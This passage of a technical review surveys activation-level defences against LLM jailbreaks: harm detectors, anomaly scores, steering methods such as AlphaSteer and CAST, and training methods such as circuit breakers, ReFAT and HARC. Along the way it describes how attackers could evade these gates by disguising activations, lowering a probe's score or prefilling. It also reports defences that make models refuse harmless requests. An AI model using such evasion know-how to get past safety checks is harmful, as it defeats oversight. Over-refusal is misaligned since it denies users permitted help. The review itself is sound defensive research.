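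The detector that Yin and colleagues built is better evidence that useful information survives attacks. It combines readings from many components that differ between harmful and benign prompts, and it needs no training. They measured its performance with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms in both classes. On SALAD-Bench, which includes attacks, the detector scored 0.976 with Gemma-2B, compared with 0.270 for using the model's own refusals as a detector. Over ten datasets, the Llama 3 version averaged 0.888, slightly above WildGuard's 0.880, but the Llama 2 version averaged only 0.752. On the adversarial part of HarmBench, the Llama 2 version scored 0.797, below the 0.832 from the model's own refusals.

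In the linear model, these attacks moved activations against refusal but apparently not as far against the wider set of harm signals. They were not designed to lower this detector's score. Adaptive attacks have defeated activation detectors, as *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) shows for one published defence.

### Detecting deviation from normal activations

Some detectors have no harm direction at all. They learn what normal activations look like and flag anything far from them. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

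$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the reference prompts. A single angle cannot describe such a detector, because the direction in which its score rises fastest, $\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$, varies with the activation $h$. The $\varepsilon\sin\theta$ argument applies only to small changes, with this local direction in place of $w$.

An unusual change to the prompt tends to raise this score, which makes strange-looking attacks easier to detect. But a harmful request that produces ordinary activations would go undetected, and a harmless but unusual request could be flagged. *Revisiting JBShield* fits its reference to plainly worded prompts, both harmless and harmful, so its detector targets disguised requests and relies on the model to refuse the plain harmful ones.

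*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), a separate study from the one on 12 models, tests a simpler version called LatentBiopsy. LatentBiopsy computes the leading principal component of the last-token activations of 200 Alpaca prompts, then flags new prompts whose angle to that component is unusually large or small. It needs to flag both because harmful prompts had larger angles than benign ones in Qwen3.5-0.8B but smaller angles in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

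Across six versions of those two small models, the AUROC for AdvBench against Alpaca was 0.937 to 0.964. However, at the threshold that catches 90% of harmful prompts, only 87.5% to 92.8% of flagged prompts were harmful in a test with equal numbers of harmful and ordinary prompts. This means the detector also flagged roughly 7% to 13% of the ordinary prompts.

The angles of harmful prompts also varied 5 to 9 times less than those of benign prompts. Llorente-Saguer suggests that AdvBench's narrow sentence template may be responsible. A shared final full stop could have the same effect on a detector that uses the last token. According to the paper, the detector's robustness to prompts crafted against it is untested.

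Other detectors track a prompt's activations across layers. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) ranks reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt at each layer and records the rank of the nearest benign one. Jailbreaks tended to resemble malicious prompts in the shallow layers and benign ones in the deeper layers, and the detector flags prompts whose sequence of ranks differs from those of benign prompts. A single-layer detector could miss this pattern, and an angle measured at that layer would not show that it had.

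*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) also works layer by layer, but it bypasses the layers that look most affected by a jailbreak. In a test, this stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal answers to 94 of 100 benign prompts. Garbled output counted as a stopped jailbreak.

### A boundary around harmful activations

The activation boundary defence uses harmful prompts as its reference. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) examined more than 30,000 prompts in Vicuna-7B and found that plain harmful requests clustered, while successful jailbreaks mostly fell outside the cluster. They propose that the model recognises harm only inside a closed boundary, and that jailbreaks work by moving activations out of it.

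One experiment shifted harmful activations in random directions. Without a shift, the model resisted more than 99% of the harmful requests. At the first layer, resistance dropped sharply for shifts of length 10 to 20, and deeper layers needed larger shifts. A single linear boundary is a poor explanation for this drop, because in Vicuna's 4,096 dimensions a random shift of length 20 typically moves an activation by only about 0.3 along any given direction. A closed boundary would fit better, since a shift in almost any direction could cross it. But random shifts may also disrupt the model in general, and a garbled reply might count as a failure to refuse.

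The defence pulls unusual coordinates back towards the average for harmful prompts. It replaces a coordinate $x$ with

$$x' = \mu + \alpha\tanh\big(\beta(x-\mu)\big)$$

The result always stays within $\alpha$ of $\mu$. Coordinates near the average barely change if $\alpha\beta = 1$. With $\mu = 0$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a coordinate of 0.5 becomes 0.49, while a coordinate of 6 becomes 1.99. An automated search chose which layers to adjust and how strongly.

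The abstract reports that the defence stopped over 98% of attacks on average, but results depended heavily on the model. These are the shares of attacks that failed, on a test set of 50 requests:

| Attack | Vicuna-7B, undefended | Vicuna-7B, defended | Llama-2-7B, undefended | Llama-2-7B, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 6% | 44% | 98% | 100% |
| PAIR | 30% | 76% | 72% | 92% |
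| DeepInception | 10% | 58% | 74% | 100% |

The defended Vicuna averaged about 70%. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to Vicuna's weaker safety training, which leaves a less distinct boundary. The tuning may also matter, because they chose the settings using a variant of GCG, the attack the defence stopped completely on both models. The defence had little effect on Vicuna's general abilities, as its average quality score was 3.33 out of 5 with the defence and 3.28 without it.

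### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have compared how well detectors at different angles to a causal subspace resist adversarial inputs. *Steering Awareness* (2025) provides the nearest evidence. It trained models to detect steering vectors that researchers added to their activations, using training vectors from a single extraction method. The models detected vectors from other methods at least 67% of the time when the cosine with the training type exceeded 0.6, and almost never when it was lower. Angle therefore predicted whether detection would transfer to new vectors. But the researchers inserted these vectors directly, so the experiment doesn't show what an attacker can achieve with text.

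In a direct test, researchers would fit several detectors to the same layer of one model and match them on false-positive rate and typical margin. They would measure each detector's angle to directions that interventions have shown to cause the harmful answers. Training probes with different ridge penalties could produce a range of angles. Researchers would then tune attacks to each detector separately and count only the harmful answers it failed to flag. If the linear model is a useful guide, detectors at smaller angles should withstand larger changes in activation before they fail.

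## Overlap in steering defences and its cost to benign requests

While a detector that misjudges a harmless prompt raises a false alarm, a steering defence changes the model's activations, which can cause a refusal or a worse answer. How often this happens and how bad it is depend on two overlaps. *Vector overlap* is the overlap between the vector the defence adds and the directions benign tasks use. It affects how much steering disturbs those tasks. *Prompt overlap* is the overlap between an incoming prompt's activation and the benign subspace. Some defences use it to decide whether to steer and how strongly.

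If the harmful and benign directions overlap little, a defence could steer every prompt with little effect on benign requests. Even with high overlap, it could avoid harming responses to benign requests by not steering them.

### Removing the shared part of a steering vector

Suppose a refusal vector $r$ has length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with $b$, a unit direction that some benign task uses. Adding $r$ at strength 5 shifts the benign readout $b \cdot h$ by $5 \times 0.6 = 3$. Orthogonalisation subtracts the shared part from the vector:

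$$r_\perp = r - (r\cdot b)\,b$$

Adding $r_\perp$ at strength 5 leaves the benign readout unchanged, but it moves the activation along $r$ by only $5 \times (1 - 0.6^2) = 3.2$. Moving it by the full 5 requires a strength of $5/0.64 \approx 7.8$.

The stronger push can disturb other tasks. Since $r_\perp$ has length 0.8, the push is now 6.25 long instead of 5. Suppose another benign task uses a direction $b_2$ perpendicular to $r$, with $b = 0.6r + 0.8b_2$. The original push, $5r$, did not affect that task, but the new push is $5r - 3.75b_2$, so protecting $b$ disturbs it. Removing both $b$ and $b_2$ from $r$ would leave nothing, because $r$ lies in the plane they span.

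More generally, if a share $s$ of the refusal vector's squared length lies inside a benign subspace, removing that part requires multiplying the steering strength by $1/(1-s)$ to keep the same movement along $r$. This makes the added vector $1/\sqrt{1-s}$ times as long. These factors are 1.56 and 1.25 at the example's 36%, and 33 and 5.8 at 97%, the share that 50 components, each at 82 degrees to $r$, would contain. Orthogonalisation therefore needs little extra strength when the overlap is small, but is impractical when the overlap is nearly complete.

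A compromise is to subtract only a fraction $\kappa$ of the shared part:

| Fraction removed, $\kappa$ | Benign shift at strength 5 | Movement along $r$ at strength 5 | Strength needed to move 5 along $r$ | Benign shift at that strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 7.8 | 0 |

Movement along $r$ is only a proxy for refusal. If later layers respond only to the part of $r$ perpendicular to $b$, then $r_\perp$ at strength 5 causes as much refusal as the original vector, and no extra strength is needed. If they respond only to the shared part, $r_\perp$ causes no refusal at any strength. Orthogonality at one layer also does not ensure that the representations are independent, so steering may still affect the benign task through later layers.

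### False-refusal vectors

An early use of partial orthogonalisation was to reduce refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) computed two vectors from 128 prompts of each type. The refusal vector was the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean activation on harmless ones. For the false-refusal vector, they replaced the harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound harmful and that the model tended to refuse.

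They wanted to remove the false-refusal vector from the model without weakening its refusal of harmful requests. This is the worked example with the roles changed, because the part to protect is now refusal itself. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the modified false-refusal vector is

$$w_\kappa = w - \kappa\,(w\cdot r)\,r$$

In Llama-2-7B-chat, removing the unmodified false-refusal vector made the model answer nearly half of harmful requests. Removing the fully orthogonalised version ($\kappa = 1$) avoided most of that damage:

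| Vector removed from the model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| Refusal | 93.0% | 100% |
| False refusal | 46.1% | 100% |
| False refusal, orthogonalised | 3.1% | 65.6% |

The two vectors clearly had related effects. Some of their geometric overlap may be an artefact of the harmless sample they share.

Lowering $\kappa$ made the model more permissive. When asked how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, the model refused at $\kappa = 1$, gave a reluctant answer full of warnings at 0.8, and explained the method at 0.6. If the original cosine with the refusal vector had been 0.6, these settings would have reduced it to 0, 0.15 and 0.29. There is no correct setting, because people disagree about which ambiguous requests a model should answer.

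Across five Gemma and Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, removing the orthogonalised vector raised the share of look-alikes they answered by 13 to 51 percentage points. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at most about 4 points, and scores on two general tests, MMLU and ARC-C, fell by about 1 point or less. As a further safeguard, Wang and colleagues discarded any candidate vector that changed the model's next-word probabilities too much. They also chose the most effective candidate again after orthogonalising. In Llama 3, the best refusal vectors came from around layer 13, while the best false-refusal vectors after partial orthogonalisation came mostly from layer 24. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from choosing a vector from a different layer rather than from the subtraction.

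Adding the refusal vector, as a steering defence would, made Llama-2-7B-chat safer, but the model answered fewer benign requests that look harmful and did worse on MMLU and ARC-C. Removing a direction therefore had fewer side effects than adding one in these tests. Adding the vector also raised TruthfulQA scores, apparently because the test rewards cautious answers, so a single benchmark can make over-refusal look like an improvement.

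### How AlphaSteer limits steering to unusual activations

Orthogonalisation changes the vector but still applies it to every prompt. Conditional activation steering (CAST) keeps the vector fixed and adds it only when the similarity between the prompt's activation and a stored reference passes a threshold. AlphaSteer (2025) varies the steering strength continuously, using a three-step procedure at each steered layer.

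The first step finds directions in which the activations of benign prompts have almost no component. The last-token activations of many benign prompts form the columns of a matrix $H_b$. The eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^\top$ with eigenvalue zero span its null space, where none of these activations has any component. With more prompts than dimensions, few eigenvalues are exactly zero, so Sheng and colleagues treat a chosen percentage of the smallest ones as zero. The corresponding eigenvectors form the columns of $\hat U$, and multiplying an activation by $\hat P = \hat U \hat U^\top$ keeps only the part that lies in this approximate null space.

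The second step learns a map $\tilde\Delta$ from the remaining part of each malicious activation to the refusal vector. Let the columns of $H_m$ be malicious activations, and let $R$ contain one copy of $r$ for each of them. The map minimises

$$\lVert \tilde\Delta \hat P H_m - R\rVert_F^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \tilde\Delta \hat P\rVert_F^2$$

where the second term, weighted by $\alpha$, discourages overfitting. The third step applies the result while the model runs:

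$$h' = h + \lambda\,\tilde\Delta \hat P h$$

The learned matrix is simpler than it looks. Every column of $R$ is the same vector $r$, so the solution always outputs a multiple of $r$:

$$\tilde\Delta\hat P h = (a\cdot h)\, r, \qquad a = \hat P\big(\hat P H_m H_m^\top \hat P + \alpha \hat P\big)^{+}\hat P H_m \mathbf 1$$

where $^+$ is the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse, and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. AlphaSteer is thus an ordinary refusal vector whose strength depends on a linear probe $a$, and the probe can use only directions that benign prompts barely occupy.

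For example, suppose activations have three numbers and benign prompts use only the first two. Let $r = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, which has a cosine of 0.6 with the first benign axis, and suppose that the malicious training prompts all have 2 as their third number. Without a penalty, the learned probe is $a = (0, 0, 0.5)$. At strength 5, AlphaSteer then makes these changes:

| Prompt | Activation | $a\cdot h$ | Vector added |
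|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (4, 1, 0) | 0 | None |
| Harmful, similar to the training prompts | (4, 1, 2) | 1 | (3, 0, 4) |
| Harmful but disguised | (4, 1, 1) | 0.5 | (1.5, 0, 2) |
| Harmless but unusual | (1, 3, 2) | 1 | (3, 0, 4) |

The ordinary prompt is unaffected. The unusual harmless prompt gets the full push, which shifts its first benign readout by 3, as in the orthogonalisation example. The null-space constraint applies to the map's input, not to the vector it adds, so AlphaSteer controls prompt overlap but leaves vector overlap unchanged. It protects benign prompts only to the extent that they resemble those used to build $H_b$.

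Treating a smaller percentage of eigenvalues as zero protects more benign directions, but it may discard the difference between harmful and benign prompts. The method can still work when harmful and benign activations have high mode subspace overlap, because a harm signal along a low-variance direction can survive the projection.

### AlphaSteer's safety and utility results

Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using seven types of jailbreak built from 100 AdvBench requests. They measured utility as the average score on XSTest, a test of general instruction-following and two maths tests. The table compares the original model, a plain refusal vector and AlphaSteer:

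| Model and defence | Jailbreaks stopped | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 48% | 92.4% | 67.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain vector | 100% | 4.0% | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer | 92% | 91.2% | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 21% | 97.2% | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain vector | 100% | 71.6% | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaSteer | 97% | 95.6% | 75.9 |
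| Gemma-2-9B, none | 25% | 82.0% | 63.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, plain vector | 99% | 6.0% | 2.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlphaSteer | 98% | 79.2% | 62.4 |

In Qwen, the plain vector cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 96% to 1%, while AlphaSteer scored 95%. Both methods add the same direction, so these results are strong evidence that controlling when and how hard to steer can prevent most of the harm to benign users.

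A poor gate can cancel the benefit of conditional steering. CAST answered 76% to 94% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest, yet scored 0% on both maths tests in all three models. Sheng and colleagues attribute the zero scores to CAST's rules classing maths problems as malicious. A gate can therefore do well on XSTest and still fail completely on a common kind of request.

AlphaSteer's protection was uneven, and it stopped only 63% of the Cipher attacks on Llama. The seven attack types all predate AlphaSteer, so the results are little evidence of how well it would stop an attacker who knows about the probe and tries to lower its score. Sheng and colleagues also note that AlphaSteer's effectiveness on larger models and on reasoning models is unknown.

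### Gates tied to a benign reference

A defence that steers less when an activation looks benign can miss a harmful prompt that produces such an activation. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, argues that this applies to any defence that decides whether to intervene by comparing an activation at a single layer with a benign reference, such as a subspace, a null-space projection or a cone around a typical benign activation. Repeating the check at every generated token does not help if the activations at those tokens also look benign.

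The paper also compared four defences and an undefended baseline on seven models of 7 to 31 billion parameters. It originally reported that, on two of the models with AlphaSteer, attacks succeeded 0% of the time using GCG, AutoDAN and intent laundering but 50% of the time using prefilling. In a later note, Mitra states that errors in the evaluation code leave all the empirical results unsupported, including the prefilling weakness, so these figures are not evidence for or against AlphaSteer.

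The general argument does not depend on the experiments, but it is close to true by definition, since a gate that does not trigger in a region will not trigger on attacks inside it. Experiments are needed to test whether an attacker can find inputs that reach the region and still get a harmful answer. The paper's argument that prefilling does this relied on the withdrawn results.

AlphaSteer's push is proportional to $a\cdot h$, so an attacker could gain something without reaching the benign subspace. Halving $a\cdot h$, for example, may weaken the push enough to prevent a refusal. The $\varepsilon\sin\theta$ argument for detectors applies here too, with the probe $a$ scaled to length 1. If the harmful answer depends on directions outside the benign subspace, an attacker cannot remove all of that signal without losing the answer. A complete disguise is possible at the steered layer if the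 answer depends only on directions inside the subspace. Steering at several layers would make the attacker's task harder, because the activation would have to look benign at each of them.

### When a cosine predicts the effect of steering

Measuring overlap would be most useful if it let developers predict side effects before steering a model. Two studies from 2026 used different reference directions and reached different conclusions about whether overlap predicts side effects.

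Li, Fastowski and colleagues (March 2026, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*) tested vectors for behaviours not explicitly tied to refusal, such as sycophancy and openness, on six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. For each vector, they measured its cosine with the refusal direction and how fast the attack success rate changed as they increased the steering strength. The correlation between the two was −0.92 to −0.95 in five of the models, but the smallest, Qwen 3B, showed no relation (0.15). In those five, attacks succeeded less often with vectors that pointed towards refusal and more often with vectors that pointed away from it. In Qwen 32B, an increase of 0.1 in the cosine went with a fall of about 19 percentage points in attack success per unit of strength.

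The correlations come from few vectors. The p-value for Qwen 3B implies nine, and with nine points a correlation of −0.93 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.70 to −0.99. The correlations are also for prefix injection, the attack with the clearest effect. Still, a coincidence is unlikely because five models agree.

To test whether the refusal component caused the effect, Li and colleagues removed it from each vector before steering. The average effect on attack success shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. It should have nearly disappeared if the component along this one direction were the whole mechanism. They suggest that refusal uses several directions, or that later layers regenerate the removed component. Vectors with a higher cosine with the refusal direction may also share other properties that strengthen refusal. The cosine would then predict the effect well in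 this set of vectors but could fail in another. That might help explain why Ong and colleagues, who studied far more behaviours, found no positive correlation between similarity to refusal and the measured effect on refusal.

Li and colleagues also measured false refusals in the Qwen models, but for only two vectors. Steering along a vector that pointed towards refusal sharply increased refusals of benign prompts, and steering along one that pointed away reduced them. These results match the prediction from vector overlap, but two vectors chosen from opposite ends of the range cannot show how accurate that prediction is.

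The October study is Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*. It examined models that read images as well as text, using cases in which harm arises from the combination of an image and a caption. An intervention counted as selective if it removed the model's internal signal for this kind of harm without making benign examples look harmful. A classifier reading the model's internal features scored both outcomes. In LlavaGuard, a 7-billion-parameter safety model, the cosine between a direction and the average benign activation was no guide to selectivity:

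| Direction removed | Cosine with benign mean | Harm signal suppressed | Benign examples preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 8180 | 0.129 | Yes | No |
| Harmful mean minus benign mean | 0.264 | Yes | Yes |
| Feature 1519 | 0.833 | Yes | Yes |
| Average of ten features | 0.870 | Yes | Yes |

The direction with the least overlap did the most damage, while the two with the most overlap did none. These results cover only a few directions in one model, and the effect on written answers was far smaller than the effect on the internal signal. Fully removing the selected directions lowered the share of unsafe answers from 95.5% to 92.0% according to one automated judge and from 91.0% to 83.5% according to another. In a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, however, removing a feature that the study labels "high-overlap" lowered the benign score from about 0.83 to 0.15.

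The two studies are compatible because the cosine with a reference direction predicts an effect only if that direction is related to the effect. Researchers select a refusal direction for its ability to change refusal, so it probably points roughly along the gradient of refusal, the direction in which a small push changes refusal the most. The benign mean is only the average of benign activations, so it includes whatever all prompts have in common, and changing that part may not affect the model's judgement.

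A direction's cosine with the mean benign activation can be a misleading measure of how much removing that direction affects benign prompts. Suppose the mean is (10, 1), and the model treats a prompt as benign if its second number is above 0.5 and as harmful otherwise. The first axis has a cosine of 0.995 with the mean, but a prompt at the mean still counts as benign after that axis is removed, because its second number is still 1. Removing the second axis sets that number to 0 and makes the prompt look harmful, even though the axis has a cosine of only 0.10 with the mean.

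| | Li and colleagues | Park, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference direction | Refusal, chosen for its effect | Average benign activation |
| Intervention | Adding a vector | Removing a feature or direction |
| Outcome | Attack success in written answers | Scores from an internal classifier |
| Did the cosine predict it? | Yes, in five of six models | No, in one model |

A reference direction for benign side effects should therefore come from interventions that change performance on benign tasks. Other differences between the studies may also matter, such as whether they added or removed directions and which outcomes they scored.

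### Measuring side effects in behaviour

Developers can also measure side effects directly by testing the steered model on behaviours they did not mean to change. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, did this with 18 datasets covering nine areas, including bias, social behaviour, reasoning and moral judgement. Their main tests used three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They define entanglement as the typical size of the change on datasets outside the area they steered:

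$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

Here $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$. The root mean square counts improvements as well as losses and gives extra weight to large changes. If steering lowered one of nine scores by 30 points and left the others unchanged, entanglement would be 10 points.

Steering changed moral and political judgement the most, along with social behaviours such as agreeing uncritically with users. These changes exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. Reasoning changed by less than 2% in every case, so a developer who tested only reasoning would conclude that steering had almost no side effects.

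Siu and colleagues also tested two ways to limit the damage. One was to reject any combination of vector and strength that changed next-word probabilities on Alpaca prompts by more than a set amount. Dropping this filter often more than doubled entanglement. The other was to steer conditionally, as CAST does. For refusal, conditional steering was as effective as unfiltered steering and caused about as little entanglement as filtered steering. It did worse for bias, because the bias prompts resembled the Alpaca prompts used to set the condition, so steering activated when it should not have.

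In their refusal experiments, Siu and colleagues removed refusal but did not add it, because adding a refusal vector is known to make models refuse indiscriminately. Their results show that refusal is connected to other behaviours, but a defence that increases refusal would not necessarily change those behaviours in the opposite way.

*PatchBench* tests steering as a defence and checks for side effects on harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built it from 400 harmful requests that eight open models had answered, 50 for each model. For each request, they generated 19 variants with the same harmful intent and 10 harmless prompts, five that copied the request's structure and five that reused its alarming words. One score is the share of harmful versions that the steered model refuses, and the other is the share of harmless prompts that it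 does not refuse.

Canesse and colleagues tested AlphaSteer, CAST, a plain refusal vector and AdaSteer, which adjusts steering strength using a harmfulness signal. The main tests covered four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Steering that stopped most nearby harmful requests could also cause severe over-refusal of the harmless neighbours, even when the MMLU score barely changed. AlphaSteer's good results on maths and XSTest are compatible with this finding, because a null space built from one set of benign prompts protects similar prompts but may not cover a harmless request phrased almost exactly like an attack. The tests scored refusals, so they would not detect an answer that became less accurate.

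### Curvature as an alternative to overlap

Vectors that are almost parallel can have different effects if the model is very sensitive to the small part in which they differ. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measure this sensitivity with curvature. Let $L(v)$ be a loss that is low when the steering vector $v$ produces the intended behaviour. For a small change $\delta$ to the vector,

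$$L(v+\delta) \approx L(v) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, called the steering Hessian. The eigenvectors of $H$ with the largest eigenvalues in absolute terms are sharp directions, along which a small change has a large second-order effect. Along flat directions, it has very little.

They studied sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each of three layers, they estimated the 15 sharpest directions from 12 prompts. These directions typically accounted for 1% to 5% of a steering vector's squared length. Across the 36 combinations of model, task and layer, steering with that part alone gave the wrong behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs. Subtracting it reduced the curvature along the vector by a median factor of 4, and written answers improved in all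 25 conditions they tested. Removing 5% of the squared length rotates a vector by only 13 degrees, so the correction would hardly show in a cosine.

The evidence that sharp directions work against the intended behaviour is less clear. On three of the four tasks, the complete steering vector also had the wrong sign at most layers, so the reversal was not unique to its sharp part. A large second derivative indicates that the model is sensitive to a push in that direction, but not whether the push will help or harm. The improvement in written answers is more useful evidence for a developer because it comes from testing the corrected vector directly.

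Azizi and colleagues computed curvature for the behaviour they wanted to produce. The cost to benign requests needs a similar calculation on benign prompts. For a small push $\delta$, the change in the model's next-word probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta = \tfrac12\sum_i f_i\,(e_i\cdot\delta)^2$$

Here the $e_i$ are perpendicular unit directions, and $f_i$ measures how sensitive the probabilities are to movement along $e_i$. Averaging this over benign prompts gives a form of vector overlap that weights each direction by its effect on the output. A plain overlap score weights every direction in the benign subspace equally.

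Weighting by sensitivity can change which part of a vector matters most. Suppose 4% of a refusal vector's squared length lies along a direction with a sensitivity of 100, and the other 96% along directions with a sensitivity of 1. The 4% then accounts for about 81% of the predicted change. Siu and colleagues' filter measures the same kind of change by running the steered model on benign prompts. Running the model is more reliable when steering is strong, because the formula is accurate only for small changes.

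## Training that changes the geometry

A steering defence is limited to the angles a model already has, but training can change them. If training changes an angle and the model then resists more attacks, that is stronger evidence that geometry affects robustness than a correlation across existing models, which differ in many other ways. But most training defences also teach the model to refuse harmful requests, which would make it safer whatever happened to the angles. Pan and colleagues also found that ordinary safety training already shifts activations along several directions. A good control is therefore a second model trained in the same way on the same data, without the part that targets the geometry.

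### Circuit breakers

The circuit breakers that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024 change the angle between a model's activations before and after training. Let $h_0$ be the original model's activation on some text and $h$ the trained model's activation on the same text. Training minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0, \cos(h, h_0)\big), \qquad L_{\text{benign}} = \lVert h - h_0\rVert$$

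The harmful term only pushes harmful activations to be at right angles to the old ones, so they may end up close to benign ones.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) retested circuit breakers against four attacks: PAIR, PAP, DeepInception and CodeAttack. The average attack success rate fell from 43% to 12% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 63% to 51% in Qwen2.5-7B. Over-refusal, measured on harmless XSTest prompts, stayed at about 11% in Llama and fell from 9% to 6% in Qwen.

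They also fine-tuned both models on ordinary refusals. This lowered attack success to 16% in Llama and 26% in Qwen, so in Qwen fine-tuning stopped many more attacks than circuit breakers did. But it raised over-refusal to 24% and 34%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the right angle, because the two methods also treat benign prompts differently. A closer control would keep the benign term and move harmful activations just as far without turning them, such as by changing their length. If this control worked equally well, the benefit would come from disrupting harmful activations and not from the angle.

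### Training without the refusal signal

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) teaches a model to refuse even when its refusal signal is missing. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, recompute the difference-in-means refusal direction $r$ throughout training. On harmful prompts, they replace the activation's component along $r$ with the average for harmless prompts, $\mu_B$:

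$$h' = h - (r\cdot h)\,r + (r\cdot \mu_B)\,r$$

The model then has to produce a refusal from the altered activation. It can lower its training loss only by using information elsewhere in the activation, so the method changes how much refusal depends on one direction. The method does not aim for any particular angle.

The idea came from a study of four attacks on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Yu and colleagues measured the average shift from the original activation to the attacked one, using prompts on which an attack succeeded. The shifts pointed away from the refusal direction, and the cosines were well above those for a direction computed from random splits of the same prompts. The random-split direction is a good baseline because it accounts for uneven variance in the activations.

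They then restored the component along $r$ to its average for unattacked harmful prompts, and the attacks mostly failed. This shows that restoring the component is enough to bring back refusals. It is weaker evidence that the attacks work by removing the component, because adding a refusal direction can also make a model refuse harmless prompts.

Yu and colleagues also argue that removing this component approximates the most damaging change an attacker could make to the activations. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the closest of 99 random directions to any fixed direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with it. If the effect of a small push is proportional to its cosine with the gradient, the refusal direction could have a larger effect than all 99 and still be far from the worst case.

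In all three models, ReFAT lowered the success rates of a range of attacks and preserved general abilities such as question answering. It also needed much less computation than earlier adversarial training, which has to run an attack to create each training example. Over-refusal is a risk, because the model learns to refuse prompts whose component along $r$ looks harmless. Training on the same refusals without altering the activations would help to isolate the effect of the geometry, as would a second control that replaces the component along an unrelated direction with similar variance.

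### Coupling harmfulness to refusal

A model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it, because harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) is designed to bring these two directions closer together. A defence may need little overlap with benign activity but close alignment between the harmfulness and refusal directions, so training should not always aim for more separation.

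Chua and colleagues extended the analysis from the prompt to the response by averaging activations over the first 32 response tokens and computing a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from them. In successful jailbreaks using the DAN and PAIR attacks, a strong harmfulness signal appeared while the model wrote the harmful answer. PAIR had suppressed this signal in the prompt. With CodeAttack, the harmfulness and refusal signals were both weak in the prompt and only moderate in the response.

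For each harmful prompt, HARC measures the cosine $p_{\text{harm}}$ between the activation at the end of the user's words and the harmfulness direction. It also measures the cosine $p_{\text{ref}}$ between the activation at the end of the template and the refusal direction. The coupling losses for harmful and benign prompts are

$$L_h = \max(0, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

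$$L_b = \max(0, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $m$ is a margin that both cosines should reach on harmful prompts. HARC applies the same losses to the response, using the response directions. Two more terms train explicit refusals and keep the model's word probabilities on benign prompts close to the original's. HARC acts on up to four layers and recomputes the directions every 200 steps.

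These losses do not include the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions. Both cosines could reach the margin while the directions stayed perpendicular, because the directions come from activations at different tokens. In both models, however, the directions moved closer together in the trained layers and stayed closer in the layers above.

The table compares HARC with other training methods. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and RepBend is another method that reshapes activations. Attack success is the average over the four attacks, and over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest prompts refused.

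| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success | Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal | Qwen2.5-7B, attack success | Qwen2.5-7B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| DPO | 6.7% | 48.8% | 32.4% | 16.5% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |
| HARC and DPO | 1.5% | 10.0% | 26.0% | 5.7% |

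With or without DPO, HARC greatly reduced attack success and also reduced over-refusal in both models, which no other method in the table did. HARC alone did not have the lowest attack success in either model, and it left average scores on general tests unchanged. In Llama-3.1-70B, success rates for PAIR, PAP and DeepInception fell below 1%, and the rate for CodeAttack fell from 69% to 24%.

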